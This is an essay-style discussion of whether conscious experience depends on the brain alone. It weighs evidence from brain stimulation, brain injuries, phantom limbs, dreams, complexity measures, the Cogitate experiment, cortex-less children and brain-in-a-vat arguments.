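In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, invited 7,685 English-publishing philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. Its question about consciousness offered five views. The figures below come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and cover the 1,020 people who answered that question and felt familiar enough with it. The first column counts everyone who accepted a view or leaned towards it, and the second leaves out people who chose more than one view.

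| View of consciousness | Accept or lean towards | Choose this view alone |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.0% | 29.5% |
| Dualism | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Identity theory | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| Panpsychism (experience is present in the basic constituents of matter) | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Eliminativism (there is no such thing as experience in the usual sense) | 4.5% | 3.8% |

The remaining 29.1 per cent gave some other answer or combined several. Searle's position was not among the choices, so his followers are either in that group or chose a label he would reject. Most of the sample chose to answer questions beyond those PhilPapers assigned them, which may skew the figures towards people interested in the topic.

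On the broader question about the mind, 51.9 per cent of 1,733 respondents favoured physicalism and 32.1 per cent opposed it. Physicalists can evidently reject the identity theory, and many of them adopt functionalism instead. Even so, 62.4 per cent of those who answered thought that there is a hard problem of consciousness, the question of why physical processes come with experience, and 29.8 per cent thought that there isn't.

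The survey question closest to Kripke's argument was about zombies, imaginary physical duplicates of people that have no experience. The most popular answer, at 36.5 per cent, was that zombies are conceivable but not possible, which is what an identity theorist who accepts Kripke's account of necessity ought to say. 24.4 per cent thought zombies were possible, and 16.4 per cent thought no one can coherently conceive of them.

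## What happens when the brain is stimulated, damaged or put to sleep

Smart thought the evidence overwhelmingly favoured the brain over the heart or the liver as the organ of experience. The most useful evidence comes from people in whom the brain changes while the eye or the rest of the body does not, or the reverse. A surgeon's electrode changes the brain while the eye and the scene stay the same. A stroke can destroy part of the brain and spare the eye. Amputation removes a hand but leaves the brain areas that served it, and in sleep the brain can stay busy while the eyes are closed and most muscles are limp.

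### Electrodes in waking patients

The brain has no pain receptors, so a surgeon who numbs the scalp can operate on a patient who is awake. Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, treated epilepsy this way by cutting out the tissue where seizures began. Before cutting, he touched points on the cortex with a weak current and asked patients what they noticed, so that he could spare the areas they needed for speech and movement. Stimulating the back of the cortex made them see flashes or coloured lights, and stimulating the strip that receives touch signals made a hand or a lip tingle. Stimulating the temporal lobe occasionally produced richer experiences, such as an orchestra playing or a scene from the patient's past. In 1963, Penfield and Phanor Perot reported these richer experiences in 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes Penfield had stimulated. Patients who heard music still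 knew they were in an operating theatre.

Surgeons now often leave electrodes in the brain for days to find out where seizures start, and researchers can use the time for experiments. Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, stimulated the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, in 50 patients. The researchers counted a report only if the patient gave it under real but not sham stimulation, gave it again when they repeated the stimulation, and described a stronger effect when they raised the current. Stimulation changed what the patient experienced at 51 per cent of the 342 pairs of neighbouring electrode contacts. Patients felt tingling, numbness or pressure at 67 pairs, pain or heat at 56, inner sensations such as nausea at 33, anxiety or nervousness at 11, and tastes or smells at 7. Sensations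 on one side of the body were almost always on the side opposite the electrode.

Stimulation can also add to what a person sees. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues passed current through the face-selective part of a patient's fusiform cortex, and he saw a face on whatever object he was looking at. When they stimulated nearby sites that respond to colour, he saw rainbows.

Nothing on these patients' skin or in front of their eyes had changed, so a change in the brain was enough to produce a new experience in a waking patient. But such a patient has a beating heart, a working brain stem and a body that keeps sending signals to the brain, and the current only adds to that activity. The current also spreads along nerve fibres, so the tissue under the electrode may only trigger the process on which the experience depends.

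Sites where stimulation has no reported effect are hard to interpret. At the front tip of the insula, 81 of 93 electrodes in Parvizi's study produced nothing the patients could report, yet the same region became active when people had to notice a rare target and hold back a mouse click. Penfield came to doubt that the brain alone explains the mind, partly because stimulation had never made a patient decide or believe anything. That is a reason for caution about decisions and beliefs, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from the sights, sounds and feelings he did produce.

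### Tea that looked frozen

In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman, L.M., who had lost most of her ability to see motion after a blood clot damaged both sides of the back of her brain. She could still recognise objects and see colours. But when she poured tea, the stream looked frozen, and she couldn't tell when to stop because she didn't see the level rise. A car would seem far away and then suddenly very close. She could still see some slow movement, and she could tell by sound or touch that something was moving. Her damage included area MT but extended beyond it, so her case doesn't show the effect of losing MT alone.

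An injury like this shows that some part of the brain was necessary for an experience in that person. It doesn't show that the part was a constituent of the experience, since the woman in the garden would also stop seeing red if she lost her eyes. MT differs from the eye because researchers can leave the eye alone, act on MT and change what a subject reports. William Newsome's group trained monkeys to show which way a cloud of dots was drifting, then passed a small current through cells in MT that all responded most strongly to the same direction. The monkeys chose that direction more often, although the dots hadn't changed. A monkey can't explain whether the dots looked different or whether it merely felt inclined to answer differently, but together with L.M.'s case the result makes MT a much better candidate for a constituent than the eye.

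### Limbs that were never there

Most people who lose an arm or a leg continue to feel it. A simple explanation is that the brain areas that served the limb remain and other signals now activate them. But amputees used the limb for years, so an opponent of the brain-only view can say that their experience depends on their history with a real limb.

Some people feel a phantom of a limb they never had. In 1997, Ronald Melzack and colleagues collected 125 cases of people who were born without a limb or had lost one before the age of six. About a fifth of those born without a limb felt a phantom, as did about half of those who had lost one early. In 2000, Peter Brugger and colleagues studied a woman they called A.Z., who was born without forearms or legs and had felt phantoms of all four for as long as she could remember. When she moved her phantom fingers in a scanner, areas that help plan movement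 became active, but the main areas for movement and touch did not. Magnetic pulses to several parts of her cortex made her feel something in the missing hand.

A.Z. never had hands, so no hand of her own can be part of what she feels. But she had watched other people use their hands all her life, and she had upper arms to move. Her case therefore does not rule out that some history with bodies is necessary.

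Phantoms may also depend on nerves outside the brain. In 2014 Marshall Devor, a pain researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his colleagues reported that phantom pain faded for a while after local anaesthetic was injected close to the nerve cells that had once served a missing leg, which lie just outside the spinal cord. On the brain-only view, those cells cause the pain without being part of it, just as a rose causes the experience of red without being part of it. The injections can't confirm this, because the pain would go away whether they blocked a cause of it or a part of it.

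### Dreams

The most vivid dreams tend to occur in REM sleep, when the eyes move rapidly under closed lids and the brain blocks commands to most muscles. A person can dream of running down a street without running or seeing a street.

Francesca Siclari and colleagues (2017) recorded sleepers through 256 electrodes on the scalp, woke them many times a night and asked whether they had been experiencing anything. When they had, slow waves were weaker over a region at the back of the cortex, in both REM and non-REM sleep. Faster activity varied with the content of the dreams. People who had dreamed of faces, for example, had shown more of it around the fusiform face area. In a further experiment, the researchers used the recordings to predict, before each awakening, whether the sleeper would report a dream, and they were right about 87 per cent of the time. The method depends on memory, so some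 sleepers who reported nothing may have forgotten their dreams.

Damage to the cortex can affect dreams much as it affects waking sight. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, studied the dreams of several hundred neurological patients and reported in 1997 that people who lose a feature of visual experience while awake, such as colour, tend to lose it from their dreams too. But people who lose their eyes in adulthood commonly go on seeing in dreams. This contrast is some of the best evidence that visual experience depends more directly on the visual cortex than on the eyes. However, people blind from birth generally don't report visual dreams, so the brain seems to need some past exposure to light to produce them. Theorists who hold that the brain alone produces experience will count that exposure as a cause that shaped the brain long ago.

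### How complex the echo is

It is hard to tell whether a person who can't answer is having any experience. Researchers in Milan led by Marcello Massimini therefore developed the perturbational complexity index, a measure that needs no answer. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* explains that it combines brief magnetic pulses to the cortex with recordings from electrodes across the scalp. Conscious states need both integration, meaning that distant areas affect one another, and differentiation, meaning that they don't all do the same thing.

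The researchers estimate from the recordings which parts of the cortex respond to the pulse at each moment. They write a 1 wherever activity rises significantly above its level before the pulse and a 0 everywhere else, which gives a grid of places against times. A compression algorithm then counts the distinct patterns it needs to describe the grid. If the response stays near the coil, or every area does the same thing at once, the grid repeats itself and the count is low. The index compares this count, *c*, with the number expected for a random grid of the same size:

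PCI = *c* × log₂(*L*) ÷ (*L* × *H*)

Here *L* is the number of entries in the grid. *H* corrects for the share of 1s and equals 1 when half the entries are 1s. A random grid of 10,000 entries, half of them 1s, would need about 750 patterns and score about 1. A response whose grid had the same size and share of 1s would score 0.40 if it needed 300 patterns and 0.20 if it needed 150.

In the first large test, which Adenauer Casali and colleagues published in 2013, healthy people who were awake scored between 0.44 and 0.67. Those in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics midazolam, xenon and propofol scored between 0.12 and 0.31. Ketamine is a useful check because people under it stop responding but often have vivid dreams. In a study by Simone Sarasso and colleagues (2015), they scored about as high as people who were awake.

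Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) tested the index on 150 people who could say, then or later, whether they had been experiencing anything. A threshold of 0.31 classified all of them correctly. The researchers then tested 81 brain-injured patients who couldn't communicate. The index was above the threshold in 36 of the 38 who showed minimal signs of awareness and in 9 of the 43 whose doctors considered them unconscious. Those 9 may have been having experiences that nobody could detect at the bedside.

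Magnetic pulses are imprecise because they have to pass through the skull. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital instead applied brief electrical pulses directly to the brain. *Cortical Network Engagement Differs During Different States of Un/consciousness in Humans* reports that complexity and connectivity fell both in non-REM sleep and under general anaesthesia. The change was similar across the brain in sleep, but under anaesthesia it was greatest in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Unconscious brains can therefore differ even when a single measure classes them together.

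A high index is a good sign that an adult is conscious, but it doesn't follow that experience consists in complexity. The pulse goes into the cortex, the recording comes mostly from the cortex, and everyone in the benchmark group had a cortex. The threshold therefore has no clear meaning for a child without a cortex, or for an island of cortex that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain.

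### From some experiences to all of them

Put together, these findings suggest an argument for the brain-only view:

1. People hear music, see faces and feel hands when no music, face or hand is acting on their senses.
2. Changes in the brain bring these experiences about, and damage to the brain takes similar ones away.
3. So, in a living person, the right brain activity is enough for these experiences.
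4. Every other experience could come about in the same way.
5. So the right brain activity is enough for every experience.

Andy Clark objects to the fourth step. Even if some experiences occur without the usual contribution from the body or the world, it doesn't follow that all of them could, just as being able to walk to the shops doesn't mean you can walk to Australia. Noë adds a reason to think that waking experience does depend on the world. Dream scenes tend to be unstable and short on detail, and he suggests in *Action in Perception* that waking scenes are steady because the world is there to look at again.

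A brain-only theorist can reply that a dream is unstable because the sleeping brain is in an unusual state, and that the scene would be stable if an experimenter could give that brain the same signals a real garden provides. I find this plausible for the redness of the rose, since electrical current in the right place makes people see colours. I am much less certain about a whole garden that someone explores for ten minutes, because no electrode has produced anything like that.

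The third step applies only "in a living person". The body was always present, as it was in the thousand trials with the rose, so these findings do not establish its role.

### Does the brain state have to match the experience?

Noë and Thompson (2004), in *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, criticise a different part of the programme. They distinguish two ideas that scientists often hold together. The first is that every experience has a minimal neural substrate, their term for a neural correlate. The second, which they call the matching-content doctrine, is that this substrate represents exactly what the person experiences. If someone sees two grey patches, one brighter than the other, the doctrine implies that some neural system must represent two adjacent uniform patches of different brightness, and that its activity must be enough for the experience.

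The doctrine is attractive because it seems to explain why a particular pattern of firing accompanies the sight of the two patches. The connection would seem to make sense if the firing represented the patches, whereas an unrelated pattern would leave scientists with a correlation they couldn't explain.

Noë and Thompson examine the best evidence for such matches, which comes from binocular rivalry. Logothetis and Jeffrey Schall showed monkeys upward-moving bars in one eye and downward-moving bars in the other, and recorded from cells in MT. The activity of only 22 per cent of the cells changed with what the monkey reported seeing. Half of those fired when the monkey saw the cell's preferred direction, and the other half fired when that direction was shown but not seen. In a later study, about a third of cells in earlier visual areas followed the monkey's report. Noë and Thompson think that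 even the much closer correlation in the inferior temporal cortex falls short of a match.

Their reason concerns what a single cell can represent. Neuroscientists describe a visual cell by its receptive field, the patch of the scene to which it responds. A cell in MT might represent upward motion in one small patch. But a monkey sees the bars as objects against a background, at some distance and in some direction from itself, and can look harder or look away. Noë and Thompson conclude that what the cell represents may agree with the monkey's experience but is not the same as it.

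This argument works well against anyone who wants to find experience in single cells, but less well against those who look for it in large groups of cells. A population of neurons may represent what none of its members can, just as a newspaper page can represent a face though no single dot of ink does. Noë and Thompson would answer that even a population doesn't represent things from the point of view of a creature that moves and attends. They may be right, but neuroscientists do find cells that track where things are relative to the head or the hand, and others whose activity changes with attention, so how much a population leaves out is an open question.

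Noë and Thompson also think their argument casts doubt on the minimal substrate itself. That conclusion needs the further premise that whatever is sufficient for an experience must share its content. A brain-only theorist can deny this premise, because supervenience doesn't require it, but must then find another way to explain why a particular pattern of brain activity goes with seeing a rose and not with hearing a bell.

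### Two theories of the cortex on trial

Even if the brain is enough for experience, most of it may have little to do with any particular experience. The cortex makes up about 75 per cent of the human brain's mass (Cottier, 2026, *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*), and most theorists have looked for experience there. Two of the best-known theories associate experience with opposite ends of the cortex.

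Stanislas Dehaene and other defenders of global neuronal workspace theory think a person becomes conscious of something when a network in which the prefrontal cortex plays a large part takes up the information and makes it available to the rest of the brain. They call the sudden spread of activity when this happens "ignition". Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch defend integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. The theory also includes a rule for where a conscious system begins and ends. Tononi and Koch expect the main seat of human consciousness to be towards the back of the cortex.

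The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, tested both theories on 256 people and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which defenders of rival theories agree on the experiment and their predictions before anyone collects data. The volunteers saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few target pictures and did not have to respond to most of what they saw. The teams recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors around the head, and electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients.

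| | Workspace theorists expected | Integrated information theorists expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about what the person saw | Present in the prefrontal cortex | Greatest at the back of the cortex | The kind of picture could be read from both regions; the direction a face was turned could be read from the back but not from the prefrontal cortex |
| Timing | Ignition when the picture appears and again when it vanishes | Activity for as long as the picture stays | Lasting activity at the back; generally no ignition when the picture vanished |
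| Areas in step with each other | Prefrontal and visual areas | Areas within the back of the cortex, for as long as the picture stays | Frontal and early visual areas fell into step; areas at the back did not stay in step |

Each side got some predictions right and failed on one it had treated as important. I think the missing second ignition is awkward for workspace theorists, because people notice when a picture disappears. The missing synchrony is at least as awkward for the other side, which holds that connections within the back of the cortex give an experience its character. But participants saw every picture clearly, so the experiment compared different conscious contents rather than seeing with not seeing.

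Anil Seth told Scientific American that researchers always understood that one experiment wouldn't refute a theory, but hoped the wider community might shift its views. Oscar Ferrante, one of the Cogitate researchers, said much the same on The Transmitter's *Brain Inspired* podcast in 2025, and added that people rarely change their minds even after this kind of collaboration. In 1998, Koch bet Chalmers that neuroscientists would work out within 25 years how the brain produces consciousness. He conceded in June 2023, when the consortium first presented its results at a conference.

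Francis Fallon, a philosopher, and Michael Pitts, a psychologist, both contributed to the Cogitate paper. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), they write that the field has reached an impasse. They blame scientists' common-sense assumption that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious representations, and that a given thought or sight is either in the stream or out of it. They suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, full of offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

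If Fallon and Pitts are right, some standard experiments rest on a mistaken assumption. In a typical study, the researcher compares brain activity in trials where the subject saw a picture with activity in trials where the subject didn't. That works only if there is a definite list of things the subject was conscious of at each moment. Without such a list, researchers could find different correlates with different methods without anyone having made a mistake. The Cogitate design avoids part of this problem because the volunteers saw every picture, but its defenders still had to assume that seeing a picture for a second and a half is an experience that lasts a second and a half. Fallon and Pitts are revising an assumption about time, and the brain-only view could still be true if they are right.

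### Children without a cortex

Neither side in the Cogitate test looked below the cortex. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argues that focusing only on the cortex is a mistake. He uses "consciousness" to mean whatever any experience presupposes, which is close to creature consciousness, and places its main mechanism in the upper brain stem. On his account, the cortex supplies increasingly rich contents.

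Merker begins with Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who in 1954 summed up 750 operations. They removed large pieces of cortex from patients who were awake and talking. The patients lost particular abilities or kinds of information but stayed conscious throughout. Penfield and Jasper also never managed to set off a full absence seizure by stimulating the cortex, though they accidentally caused every other kind. In an absence seizure, a person stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on, often unaware of the gap. Since the abnormal activity begins in both halves of the brain at the same time, they suspected a source in the middle, below the cortex.

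Surgeons always left much of the cortex in place, however, so someone who thinks consciousness depends on the cortex can argue that the remainder was enough. Children with hydranencephaly are harder to reconcile with that view. Most of their cortex is missing, usually after a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four such children in 1999 and judged all of them conscious by ordinary neurological standards. Merker joined an internet group for parents of children with the condition and read more than 26,000 messages. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and filmed four hours of the children's behaviour. The children smiled, laughed, cried and arched their backs. They responded differently to familiar people and preferred particular toys or tunes. Some kicked at hanging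 trinkets to make a noise and seemed pleased when it worked.

These children usually keep some remnants of cortex, but Merker doubts that this tissue explains their behaviour. It is often in the visual areas at the back of the head and rarely includes the areas for hearing, yet the children tend to hear better than they see. He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She smiled, although an examination after her death found that her thalamus didn't work and that she had no neural tissue above it.

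Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, points out that behaviour alone cannot establish that these children have conscious experience. Many of the things they do, such as turning towards a sound, can also happen without any report of experience. In a commentary on Merker's article, Anton Coenen asked, "But what kind of consciousness is this?" In another, Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues allowed that the midbrain might provide a "preattentive" kind, but held that experiences of identifiable objects require the forebrain.

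Merker also draws on animal evidence, which is open to other readings. Rats without a cortex behave quite normally in many ways, but SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the brainstem conscious?* (2019) notes that they keep other structures in the cerebrum that many neuroscientists think are enough for habits. Cats that lose the visual cortex on one side ignore things on the opposite side, but a second injury, to the upper brain stem, can restore their responses. Merker takes this to show how much the brain stem can do, while the post suggests that the second injury only stops the cat from holding back its reflexes.

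I think human patients pose a more serious difficulty for Merker's account. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can point accurately to lights in the blind part of their visual field while insisting that they see nothing there, a condition Lawrence Weiskrantz called blindsight. One of the surviving routes from the eye runs through the superior colliculus, a part of the upper brain stem that has a large role in Merker's account. If that route were enough for even dim visual experience, these patients ought to mention it. Merker's defenders can say that the experience exists but never reaches the parts of the brain that produce speech. It is then hard to see what observation would count against their view.

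Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state, in which they sleep and wake but show no sign of awareness. This seems to be good evidence that consciousness depends on the cortex, but Merker argues that an adult's brain stem normally receives a great deal of input from the cortex, so sudden damage to the cortex disrupts the brain stem too. In children who lose the cortex before birth, the brain stem developed without that input. Merker's argument is reasonable, and it means that neither group is a straightforward test of whether consciousness depends on the cortex or the brain stem.

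The dispute has practical consequences, because doctors routinely classify children with hydranencephaly as vegetative. Merker reports that parents have surprised medical staff by asking for pain relief for a crying child.

### Why current in the cortex so seldom hurts

Devor and Mark Baron, a neuroscientist at Harvard Medical School, added an argument from pain in *The Neuroscientist* in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, explains that they separate the particular things a person is aware of from raw sentience, or "the me inside", which remains when someone closes their eyes and blocks their ears. They call raw sentience phenomenal consciousness and locate it in the brain stem. Most philosophers would also count seeing red as phenomenal consciousness, so Devor and Baron's distinction is closer to the one between state and creature consciousness.

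Their reasoning starts from a difference between pain and the other senses. Electrical current in the visual cortex makes people see light, and current in the auditory cortex makes them hear sounds, but current in the cortex hardly ever causes pain. Baron and Devor had already set out much of this in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (2022). They added that epileptic seizures rarely begin with pain and that damage to the cortex affects pain less than one would expect if pain happened there. Dolan mentions a patient, described in 2015, who still felt pain and reacted to it despite extensive damage to the areas that many scientists believe process pain.

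In 2001, Devor's group also found that a tiny dose of anaesthetic in one small part of a rat's brain stem left the animal unresponsive, as if under general anaesthesia. Most of those who think the cortex produces consciousness accept that the brain stem can have this effect, but they compare it to a computer's power supply, which the computer needs even though it does none of the computing. The experiment can't show whether the brain stem produces consciousness or only keeps the cortex running, because the rat would be unresponsive either way.

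The argument depends on stimulation rarely causing pain, and how often it does depends on where the electrodes are. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that Penfield got responses from 82 points on the insula in 36 patients, mostly stomach sensations, movements, tingling and warmth. It also describes a 2012 analysis, led by Laure Mazzola in François Mauguière's group in Lyon, of 4,160 stimulations across the cortex of 164 patients. Only 60 of them, or 1.4 per cent, caused pain. This is the figure that best supports Devor and Baron.

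Those 60 were not spread evenly. According to *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain*, researchers have produced pain by stimulating the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex next to it, and nowhere else in the cortex. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* likewise reports that stimulating the primary touch area produces tingling and changes of temperature without pain, whereas stimulating the upper rear part of the insula produces pain in a definite place. When Parvizi and colleagues put many electrodes in the insula, 56 of their 342 pairs (about 16 per cent) produced pain or heat, though some of those patients felt only warmth. The average current was about the same as for other sensations, so stronger current is unlikely to explain the pain.

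In the same study, only 7 pairs produced a taste or a smell, but few people would conclude from this that tasting happens in the brain stem. Electrodes scattered over the whole cortex will produce few responses from a small, deeply buried area, whatever its function. Damage to the insula also alters how people feel pain, although the patient from 2015 shows that people can still feel pain after extensive damage there. I think the rarity of pain under stimulation is therefore much weaker evidence than Devor and Baron suggest.

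They can still reply that the insula sends fibres down to the brain stem, so current in the insula could cause pain by way of the brain stem, just as current in the brain stem might cause pain by way of the cortex. The same difficulty affects Penfield's work with patients who saw lights and Newsome's experiments on monkeys. Better electrodes won't remove it, because every site in a working brain connects to others.

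Other scientists, including Solms, favour the brain stem for reasons that don't come from electrode studies. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) reviews the idea that experience began with feelings such as hunger, pain and being too hot or cold, which depend on nuclei in the upper brain stem. Block's distinction between total and core correlates allows a compromise, with the background in the brain stem and the core in the cortex, and this fits most of the evidence from adults. It leaves open whether the background is itself an experience without a cortex to add specific content, and the children Merker met, who are best placed to answer, cannot speak.

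## The brain in a vat and real isolated brains

The evidence from electrodes, injuries and dreams comes from brains inside living bodies, so it can't show whether the body does anything for experience beyond keeping the brain alive. Philosophers have tried to settle the matter by imagining a brain without a body. Suppose someone removes the brain of the woman in the garden, keeps it alive in a tank of fluid and connects its nerve endings to a computer. The computer sends the signals her eyes, ears and skin would have sent, and when the brain issues a command to turn her head, the computer changes those signals as a real turn would have. According to the story, she would notice no difference and would still seem to see a red rose.

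Most philosophers who tell this story want to know how anyone can be sure of not being such a brain. Brain-only theorists use it as an argument about what experience consists in:

1. A brain in a vat could go through exactly the same states as the brain of a living person.
2. Any brain that goes through the same states has the same experiences.
3. The brain in the vat has no body and is not in a garden.
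4. If an experience can occur without something, that thing is not a constituent of it.
5. So neither the body nor the garden is a constituent of the living person's experience.

The second premise is close to the brain-only view itself, so it needs independent support. The best support is that the brain in the vat would send out the same commands as the woman's brain, including those that make a mouth say "what a lovely rose". Someone who denies that the brain in the vat has any experience must accept that these commands would be the same with or without the experience. That is close to the consequence that makes epiphenomenalism so hard to believe.

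Thompson and Cosmelli doubt that anything could keep a brain in the right states without being a body. Andy Clark is willing to suppose that the vat works but denies that this would prove anything about the body.

### What the vat would have to do

Thompson and Cosmelli treat the vat as an engineering problem, as Daniel Dennett did at the start of *Consciousness Explained* (1991). The brain needs a case to replace the skull, and a fluid to float in that also carries away waste. It needs blood, or something very like it. A small drop in blood supply quickly affects the mind, as when someone feels dizzy after standing up too fast.

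When a group of neurons becomes more active, the vessels around it deliver more blood, and brain scanners rely on this to show which areas are working. The vat therefore needs vessels that adjust blood flow in each area. It also needs a pump, a source of oxygen and glucose, and a way to keep salts and proteins within narrow limits. In a living person, organs outside the brain do much of this work.

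The brain's needs also change with its own activity, much of which arises without any stimulus. An engineer could not adjust the supply from outside fast enough, so the brain and the supply have to regulate each other directly. Thompson and Cosmelli think equipment that does this resembles an organism more than a tank.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* that anyone who fed a brain realistic bodily signals would have built a substitute body. He also suspected that the brain's mind would not be quite normal. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro found this confused. He asked why the brain wouldn't work normally if the signals matched those from a real body. If they didn't match, he argued, the experiment would not have been carried out as described.

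Thompson and Cosmelli answer that two identical brains receiving identical signals wouldn't stay in the same state, because brains are very sensitive to small differences and full of random noise. Signals that suited one would soon be wrong for the other, so the equipment would have to keep adjusting to the particular brain it was connected to. They think a perfect match is probably impossible.

The last task is to imitate the garden. A device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the scene and with each eye movement the brain commands. Dennett argued that no computer could store all the possible responses in advance. If the woman moves her eyes three times a second and has only ten places to look each time, she could take 10³⁰ different paths around the garden in ten seconds. Dennett also thought it impossible to calculate the responses as they were needed,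 but this is less clear, because the computer has to work out only the path she actually takes. Virtual-reality headsets already do this in a crude way.

The stimulation must also not upset the chemical balance that keeps the brain alive. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best way, and probably the only way, to meet all these demands is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs, natural or artificial, and let it control them. They propose as the default assumption that any adequate vat would be a substitute body. By a body they mean a system that keeps itself going and controls its own interactions with the world, whether or not it is made of flesh.

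Thompson and Cosmelli's argument is strongest about life support. If they are right about that, the brain in the vat has a kind of body, and the third premise is false. Their argument for real sense organs is weaker, because a good enough simulation might do the same job, and then the brain would have a substitute body but there would still be no garden. Even a substitute body might be only a cause of experience or an enabling condition for it, as blood flow is on Block's account. They need a further argument that regulating a living body is part of experience, and they have one, but it doesn't depend on the vat.

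### Why the comparison may be impossible

Hurley described the general method behind the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. A philosopher divides the factors that might explain an experience into inner and outer ones, keeps the inner ones the same, changes the outer ones and asks whether the experience changes. The method works only if the inner factors are what Hurley calls unpluggable, meaning that one can disconnect them from one set of outer factors and connect them to another. An electrician can test whether a lamp or the wiring is at fault by moving the lamp to a different socket, but only because the lamp can be unplugged. Thompson and Cosmelli think that brain states cannot be disconnected from the body like this.

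The rose example shows what follows if they are right. In the original thousand trials, the woman's brain was in state N 500 times, and she had the experience on exactly those occasions. Suppose we add a thousand trials in which her brain has neither a body nor a substitute for one, and that the probability of N in these trials is zero.

| | N occurs | N does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
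| Body or substitute body | 500, all with the experience | 500, none with the experience | 1,000 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,000, none with the experience | 1,000 |

To test whether N screens off the body, a researcher would compare the probability of the experience given N and a body with its probability given N and no body. The first is 500 ÷ 500, or 1, but the second is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The brain-only theorist predicts that the experience would occur if N occurred without a body, and the enactive theorist predicts that it would not, but no trial tests either prediction. If the probability of N without a body were even 0.01, there would be about ten trials to examine.

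The empty cell doesn't favour either side. Hurley pointed out that experience may still supervene on the brain here, because the same brain state will never occur with different experiences. But if brain and body can't be tested separately, this kind of supervenience is no reason to explain experience by the brain alone. Likewise, we can't conclude that the body is a constituent of experience just because N never occurs without one, since N never occurs without blood flow either.

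Prinz leaves the body out for a different reason. Nobody has found cells outside the brain that change in step with what a person experiences, as cells in the visual cortex do. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that everyone in the experiments on such cells was already conscious, so the experiments show what changes one experience into another, not what makes a creature conscious at all. This is a fair reply, but they still have no evidence that cells outside the brain are constituents of creature consciousness, only the point that nobody has ruled it out.

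### A vat that stands in for area MT

Andy Clark thinks experience probably does depend on the brain alone, but he rejects the argument from the vat. He imagines a brain that, like L.M.'s, has lost area MT. Scientists put this brain in a vat and wire the vat's equipment deep into it to do what MT used to do, so the brain experiences motion. If having an experience in a vat showed that whatever the vat replaced was not a constituent of that experience, this case would show that MT is not part of the normal basis of seeing motion, which is absurd. The same reasoning would apply to a single neuron in a very complicated vat, and nobody would conclude that experience depends on one neuron alone.

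The mistake is in the fourth premise. An experience can occur without MT if something else does MT's work, but MT may still be a constituent of the experience in people who have an MT. Similarly, wood is part of a wooden table even though tables can be made without wood. Clark argues that the comparison is unfair if the vat does not supply everything the body and the world normally supply, and that if it does, the vat may be supplying something essential, so the experiment proves nothing.

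A defender of the argument could try to avoid the dilemma by imagining that someone records every signal that enters the woman's brain while she looks at the rose and later plays the recording to an identical brain that starts in the same state. The equipment would not respond to anything the second brain does, so it is hard to say that it plays the role of a body exploring a garden. The random differences that Thompson and Cosmelli describe would eventually make the recording stop matching the second brain's activity. They might matter very little for an experience that lasts half a second, so the recording supports the argument better for a glimpse of red than for a walk round the garden.

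Clark prefers to draw the line between brain and body by speed. Some theorists think a conscious experience requires groups of neurons to fire in step to within a few thousandths of a second. Muscles and limbs have mass and respond slowly, so they act as a low-pass filter, letting slow changes through and blocking fast ones. If experience depends on very fast exchanges, only the nervous system can take part in them, and the rest of the body can drive the process without being part of it. Clark limits the claim to human beings as they were in 2009, since a fast enough connection between a brain and a machine might change the answer.

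Thompson and Cosmelli object that light passes through the eye in a fraction of the time the brain needs to build up a coordinated response, but this doesn't show that muscles can keep up with exchanges measured in milliseconds. Their better objection is that Clark's argument concerns particular experiences, such as a flash of red, whereas being awake is a state that changes slowly enough for the body to be part of its basis. Clark's argument also depends on the theory that experience requires timing precise to the millisecond, and that theory may be wrong.

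### A brain formed by chance

Block imagines that particles moving at random happen to come together as a brain in the same state as a living person's brain. He thinks this brain would have an experience that feels the same but would not be about the same things, since the brain has never encountered them. Because no vat or other equipment performs the functions of a body, Clark's dilemma doesn't arise.

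Noë denies that a duplicate of this kind would have any experience. He thinks experience is an activity that takes time, like a dance, so a copy of someone's brain at one instant has none. Clark replies that if an experience requires a series of brain states over two seconds, one can imagine the whole series occurring by accident.

Clark concedes that Hurley raises a more serious difficulty. The laws of nature may make some sequences of brain states impossible without a body and a world to drive them. Noë gives the example of the taste of wine. He thinks that if rolling a liquid across the tongue is the only way to produce exactly that flavour, then the liquid, the tongue and the rolling are part of its physical basis. But something can be necessary to produce an experience without being part of its physical basis, just as an orchestra may need a conductor to play a certain way even though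 he makes none of the sound.

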